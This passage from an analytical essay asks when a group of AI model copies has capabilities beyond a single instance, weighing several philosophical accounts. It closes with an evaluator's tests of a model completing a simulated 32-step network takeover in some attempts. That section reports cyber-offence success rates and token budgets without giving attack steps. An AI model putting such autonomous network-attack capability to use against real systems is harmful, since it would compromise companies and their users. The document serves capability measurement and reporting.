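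Under coalition logic, a group also counts as able to do a task if some combination of its members' actions would succeed, whether or not the members will find it. For example, two copies that have to name the same city without communicating could both say Paris, so the pair counts as able to succeed. But if each copy says Paris 70% of the time and Rome 30% of the time, they match only 58% of the time. A harness that instructs both to say Paris would solve the problem. Whether the pair can do the task reliably depends on whether that instruction counts as part of the pair.

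### Comparing a collective with a single agent

*Raven* (2026), a paper from the company EverMind AI, gives a condition for when a system of agents has a new capability. In this system, a host agent splits up a job, gives the pieces to other agents and combines the results. An agent here is a model with its harness, so several agents can share one model. The system has a capability for a task if it succeeds with at least some chosen probability, such as 90%, within a fixed budget that also covers planning and messages. The capability is new if none of the available agents could reach the same standard alone with the same budget.

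Establishing this takes two separate bounds. The first is a minimum for the system. Let $\eta$ be the highest chance that the host fails to find a sound plan, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be the highest chance that step *j* fails after everything before it has gone right. Handoffs count as steps. The system's chance of success is then at least

$$(1-\eta)\Big(1-\sum_j \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

If a plan has a 2% chance of being bad and each of its ten steps fails at most 0.5% of the time, the system succeeds at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, of the time, even if the failures aren't independent. That meets a 90% standard, but only if the plan's steps fit together and each agent is as reliable inside the system as this bound assumes.

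The second bound is that each agent's chance of completing the whole job alone must be below 90%. The agents' different strengths don't guarantee this, because even if no agent can do every step of the plan, one might still solve the problem by a completely different method.

*Raven* illustrates the condition with the exclusive-or task described earlier. Two agents can each read a different bit, and a third can read neither but can combine the bits it receives. No agent alone can do better than guessing, but the three together are always right. The maximum for a single agent is certain here because each agent lacks information it cannot get.

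But the condition covers only the available agents, and the paper acknowledges that one agent able to read both bits could also solve the task. The new capability in this example comes from how somebody distributed access to the bits. For copies of one model, a stricter comparison seems appropriate, against a single instance with all the collective's tools, documents and total budget. Under that comparison, the example no longer shows a new capability.

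The stricter comparison is also hard to complete, because a single instance could run in many harnesses and no set of runs covers them all. If a particular agent fails a task 100 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 3%, but that useful upper bound applies only to that agent. In another possible harness, the instance makes all of the collective's calls in turn and clears its context between them. *Raven* draws no distinction in principle between a system of agents and a single program that can simulate it with the same tools and resources.

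The paper's new planning benchmark doesn't test the condition, because it compares plans with reference plans before any agent carries them out. *Raven* itself calls for comparisons with strong single agents that have similar models, tools, starting information and total cost.

### Cases that divide the accounts

The accounts differ little when a single call to the model reliably solves a problem, because the weights are enough. They are also compatible with explaining everything a collective does by its weights, contexts and harness, so crediting the collective with a capability doesn't require anything beyond these. Harding and Sharadin, coalition logic and *Raven* all require more than an occasional success. Wimsatt's conditions concern how a result depends on the parts, so a system can meet or fail them whether or not it is reliable.

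Repeated attempts at a hard problem are one case where the accounts differ. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 50 attempts with a perfect checker succeed 99.5% of the time. By Wimsatt's conditions, the 50 attempts are a mere aggregate. By *Raven*'s condition, the collective has a new capability if each agent it is compared with can make only one attempt, but not if one of those agents can make 50 attempts and use the checker within the budget. On the first account, the answer depends on whether the checker and the extra attempts count as background conditions. If they do, the weights have the ability to solve the problem, even though a single attempt succeeds only 10% of the time.

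The relay is nearly the reverse case. It fails all of Wimsatt's conditions, so its organisation clearly matters. But a lone instance that clears its own context would do equally well, and if the comparison includes that instance, the relay has no new capability in *Raven*'s sense. A collective's organisation can therefore matter without the collective outperforming a single agent, or the reverse, so someone who claims that a collective has a capability of its own needs to say whether they mean that its organisation matters or that it outperforms a single agent.

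The disagreement is sharper when the evidence is split. If two instances each hold half the evidence and the right answer depends on both halves, the pair can find it but neither instance can alone. If all the evidence fits in one context, Harding and Sharadin have a good reply, because giving everything to one instance only changes the prompt. If the evidence is too long for the model's context window, no single call could use all of it. Harding and Sharadin would then have to credit the weights with a capability that takes many connected calls, or treat the connected calls as a new model.

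## Which of the three routes gives the collective a new capability?

Harding and Sharadin, Wimsatt and *Raven* disagree about what it takes to have a capability. None of them discusses throughput, selection and interaction as such, so any verdict on the three routes is an inference from their accounts.

### Is the deadline part of the task?

Five copies can finish the 100-hour job from earlier within a day, and one copy can't. The deadline might be part of the task, or only a condition under which somebody wants it done. Harding and Sharadin lean towards the second reading. In their example of Kevin and the Ming vases, the background conditions include how long he gets to look at each vase. If he needs a minute and an auction house allows him ten seconds, he still has the skill. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen,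 Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of limits on computation. They compare testing a model on a tight token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

On this view, the weights can do the job, and the four extra copies only get it done sooner. But Harding and Sharadin also recognise *deployment-specific* abilities, which hold some of the conditions fixed. One copy and five copies then both have the general ability to finish the job, but only the five have the ability to finish it for a customer who needs it tomorrow.

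For some tasks, though, finishing on time is part of succeeding. The weather forecast from earlier is useless if it comes late, whereas a translation can be late and still succeed. One test is whether the same output would still count as a success if it came late. If it wouldn't, the deadline is part of the task, and the collective can do something that one copy on the same hardware can't.

*Raven*'s definition leads to much the same result. Its budget is a total of resources such as tokens or money, and elapsed time can be limited separately. Copies that divide up a job usually use at least as many tokens as one copy would, so they gain nothing when only tokens are limited, but when time is limited they can succeed where every agent working alone fails.

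### A program that picks tokens at random

Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary program called UNIFORM to show that having some chance of succeeding at a task isn't the same as being capable of it. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability, so it has some chance of producing any answer a language model could write. If that chance were enough for a capability, UNIFORM could do everything that any language model can do. They conclude that very few claims about UNIFORM's abilities are true.

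Harding and Sharadin argue that "can" has more than one meaning, so a program that has just written a proof may still lack the capability to write it. In a loose sense, UNIFORM can write the proof, since nothing prevents it. But people who evaluate models want to know whether the program succeeds reliably and because it responds to the task.

Adding a selector complicates this. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and UNIFORM chooses among 50,000 tokens. A single attempt has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right, but 150,000 attempts include the right answer about 95% of the time. With a selector that always recognizes the right answer, UNIFORM becomes part of a system that answers reliably. That system passes Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, because its answer changes when the question changes but not when the question is only reworded. UNIFORM alone fails the test, because its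 outputs have the same distribution whatever the question is.

So the system can answer the question, but only the checker contains any information about the answer. Repeated attempts can make a rare success reliable even when they come from something with no relevant ability.

### How much the selector contributes

A language model's attempts do respond to the question, so the model and the selector share the credit. Information theory suggests one way to divide it. If an attempt is right with probability *p*, a perfect selector that always ends up with a right answer contributes

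$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits of information, where each bit is worth a doubling of the success rate. The table applies this to AIME questions, which have 1,000 possible answers, and to a proof of 1,000 tokens:

| Source of the attempts | Chance that one attempt is right | Bits from the selector |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guesses at an AIME answer | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| A model that solves the question 10% of the time | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
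| UNIFORM, writing one particular proof | 1 in 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 15,600 |
| A model that finds a proof in one attempt out of three | 1 in 3 | 1.6 |

On the AIME question, the model supplies 6.7 of the ten bits that a blind guesser would need from the selector. For the proof, it supplies nearly all the bits. UNIFORM's chances of finding a proof are negligible, even though many different proofs may be valid. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems in one attempt out of three. The Lean checker contributed very little to the content of those proofs, but without it nobody would have known which attempts to trust.

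This measure extends Harding and Sharadin's argument but isn't in their paper. It ignores how hard the selector was to build and assumes that the selector makes no mistakes. But it shows why it would be misleading to give either the weights or the selector all the credit for every success. The weights can sometimes produce a right answer, and with the selector they can solve the problem reliably.

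If another instance of the same model judges the attempts, instead of an external proof checker, nothing outside the weights and the harness helps to recognise the right answer. If the judging works, the weights can both find a solution and recognise it, so there is a better case for crediting them with solving the problem.

McFadyen and colleagues tested a similar contrast with six models on five benchmarks, allowing up to 999 answers in a single run. In one condition, the models learned only that the harness had saved each answer, so they had to judge for themselves whether it was right. In the other, they learned whether each answer was right, or got a partial score on one benchmark, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. Feedback about correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of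 software engineering tasks. These were successive answers within a run, not attempts by separate copies, but the question of who selects the right answer is the same.

The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With five options and feedback after each submission, blind guessing without repeats would find the correct answer in at most five tries, which would again be UNIFORM with a checker. Even on the remaining questions, a score that depends on such feedback may not carry over to a problem whose answer nobody knows yet.

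### Voting for the favourite

A vote only makes the group return the model's most common answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right. It adds no outside information about the question.

This can make voting seem to create an ability when it is more natural to say that it made an existing one reliable. Suppose that being able to solve a problem means solving it at least 95% of the time. On the 40 easy problems among the hundred, a vote among five copies meets this standard (99.1%) and a single attempt does not (90%). But the model already favoured the right answer on all 40 without the vote. Greater reliability can still matter a lot in practice, as it did for MAKER's million moves.

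### Replacing the collective with one instance

Interaction has the best claim to produce something new, because instances that read one another's work can reach an answer that none of their separate attempts contained. That doesn't yet show that several instances were necessary. A *substitution test* could find out. It gives a single instance everything the collective had:

- the same number of tokens to read and write
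- the same tools, including any checker
- all the evidence that any member of the collective received
- the freedom to write notes, clear its context and continue from the notes.

The single instance may take longer, since it has to make its calls one after another. If it does as well as the collective, the number of instances didn't matter.

The result depends on who decides what the instance does next. Suppose the harness makes it follow the collective's schedule exactly, with the same prompts and the same text in its context at each call. As with the relay, it must then succeed equally often. The same is true of a debate, so nobody needs to run the experiment. Apart from speed, extra copies add nothing that one instance on the same schedule couldn't do. (There are exceptions, such as a job in which two actions must happen at the same moment.)

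Now suppose the instance gets only the task and the resources, and must decide how to divide the work, what to write down and when to clear its context. The instance can fail this version of the test, and if it does, the collective's success came partly from a plan that the instance couldn't produce by itself.

The share-price puzzles of Jwalapuram and colleagues would be a good way to test this. GPT-5 solved 57.0% of them with a vote and 96.5% in a team that the researchers designed. If one instance of GPT-5 with a Python tool and control over its own context also solved about 96%, the model could evidently devise the plan as well as carry out the steps. If it stayed near 57%, much of the team's gain would be due to the researchers' plan.

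McFadyen and colleagues made a related comparison between one long run and several shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on medical questions and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only had to give an answer. It worked worst on tasks where the model acted in a persistent environment, such as a computer terminal. But the shorter runs didn't exchange messages, so the comparison doesn't show whether one instance could match a team that did.

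### How many instances are there?

A defender of collectives might say that the substitution test is unfair, because an instance that repeatedly clears its context and restarts from notes looks a lot like a collective.

This objection has some merit. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, whenever the context grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model had written, which engineers call *compaction*. This let a run use up to 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat each run as one trajectory, but it could equally count as a relay in Anchan and Sen's terms or a single thread in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's. Counting instances is partly a matter of convention, because the label doesn't change the weights or the text that each call reads.

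A model in Harding and Sharadin's sense only scores the next token, so even an ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 connected calculations. If we never credited the weights with a result that took many connected calculations, we couldn't credit them with writing a letter. But if we counted every set of connected calls as one instance, a team of 64 copies would also be one instance, and we couldn't ask whether many copies outperform one.

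Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing quantities that don't depend on how they count instances, such as the number of calls, the input to each call, the length of the longest context, and how many calls had to wait for earlier ones. A relay with 20 instances and a single instance that clears its context 19 times can be identical on all of these measures. The claim that short contexts with notes beat one long context is then true of both, whereas the claim that 20 agents beat one is true only if we choose to count 20 agents.

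### The same weights can fail

On the longest ledgers, the relay sometimes got the final balance right, while the continuous run, using the same weights, always got it wrong. The weights were necessary for the relay's success, but because both runs used them, the relay's advantage came from its arrangement. This answers the objection that every capability of a collective really belongs to the shared weights because they are involved in everything it does.

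Harding and Sharadin could answer that the continuous run *masked* an ability that the weights had all along. In their example, someone may be unable to break a vase while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap, yet still have the general ability to break it. Similarly, a long context might prevent the model from using an ability to keep accounts.

How convincing that answer is depends on what the arrangement supplies. In the ledger relay, clearing the context mainly removes an obstacle, and the model writes the notes itself. The relay therefore seems to reveal an ability the model already had, although Anchan and Sen decided what each note should contain. MAKER's designers put the strategy for the puzzle in every prompt, and the share-price team had a plan from experts and a Python program to carry it out. Because those two arrangements supplied part of the solution, it is more accurate to attribute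 the ability to do the steps to the weights and the ability to do the whole task to the collective.

The arrangement isn't enough by itself either. The share-price team hardly helped GPT-4o but helped GPT-5 a great deal, so a claim about such a team should name both the model and the harness.

### What each route supports

The table shows what each account would let someone claim:

| Route | Harding and Sharadin | Wimsatt | *Raven* |
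|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | The weights can do the job, unless the task itself has a deadline that one copy can't meet | Total output is a mere aggregate, but meeting a deadline isn't | A new capability only if there is a separate limit on time |
| Selection with an external checker | The weights can solve the problem, if the checker counts as a background condition | A mere aggregate | A new capability only if no single agent can make as many attempts and use the checker |
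| Selection by vote | The weights already had the ability, and voting makes it reliable | The result depends on organisation, even without messages | A new capability only if no single agent can collect and count as many answers |
| Interaction | The weights have the ability, or the connected calls form a new model | The result of a relay depends on its organisation | A new capability compared with one uninterrupted run, but not with one instance on the same schedule |

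Interaction therefore gives the best reason to say that a collective has a capability the model's weights lack. The claim is most convincing when the arrangement supplies something the model couldn't work out alone. Even then, the capability comes from how the calls are connected, not from the number of copies.

### One attack, several claims

People who report that a model or collective "can" do something often don't specify which of these claims they mean. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show how much this can matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How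 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) completed it in 6 of 10.

If these were the true success rates and attempts were independent, they would imply:

| Event | April checkpoint | May checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 30% | 60% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 66% | 94% |
| All three succeed | 3% | 22% |

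The model had taken over the network three times in April, so it was true to say then that it could. If the standard is success in at least half of attempts, the April result fell short and the May result passed. Neither would meet a 90% standard. The ten attempts weren't a collective, because nobody combined them. "Three copies can take over the network" is a claim about selection. The evaluators didn't test it directly, and the table gives only a calculation.

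Ten attempts per checkpoint give only rough estimates of these rates. If both checkpoints had a 45% success rate, their results over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which is further evidence that it is stronger. Both checkpoints are called "Mythos Preview", but Harding and Sharadin count a model as new whenever further training changes its weights. Anyone making a claim about what the weights can do should therefore specify the checkpoint.

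The token budget for each attempt matters just as much. In April, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten copies with 10 million tokens each have the same total budget as one copy with 100 million, but all ten would probably fail. On shorter security tasks, AISI estimated that the best models could complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same success rate.

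Applying the results to real attacks also takes some care. AISI gave the model access to the network, which had no active defenders, and didn't penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert the security staff and make the next one less likely to work. The attempts would then no longer be independent, and the formula for at least one success in three attempts would overestimate the attacker's chances.

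A single attempt may also use more than one context. McFadyen and colleagues say the data for The Last Ones came from a protocol nearly identical to their own, which used compaction. A reader told only that "one agent" completed the attack can't tell whether it worked in one continuous context or passed summaries to itself many times.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the evaluation company Irregular, recommends some of the reporting that would show these differences. It calls for evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and it discusses Irregular's measure of *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If attempts at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens in both months, the cost per success was at most 333 million tokens in April and 167 million in May.

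Cost per success can help decide when to start a new copy. AISI and Irregular found that it first falls as the budget for each attempt grows, then rises. A long run may continue after a fatal mistake or keep following an approach that won't work. Past the lowest point, the tokens are better used on a new attempt.

For a collective, evaluators should also state how many attempts it made, what selected the final answer, and which instances could read one another's work. With those details, the April result might read: "The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 separate attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, network access and no active defenders. No messages passed between the attempts, and no selector chose among them." If the harness summarised earlier work during an attempt, the report should add when it did so and what it kept.
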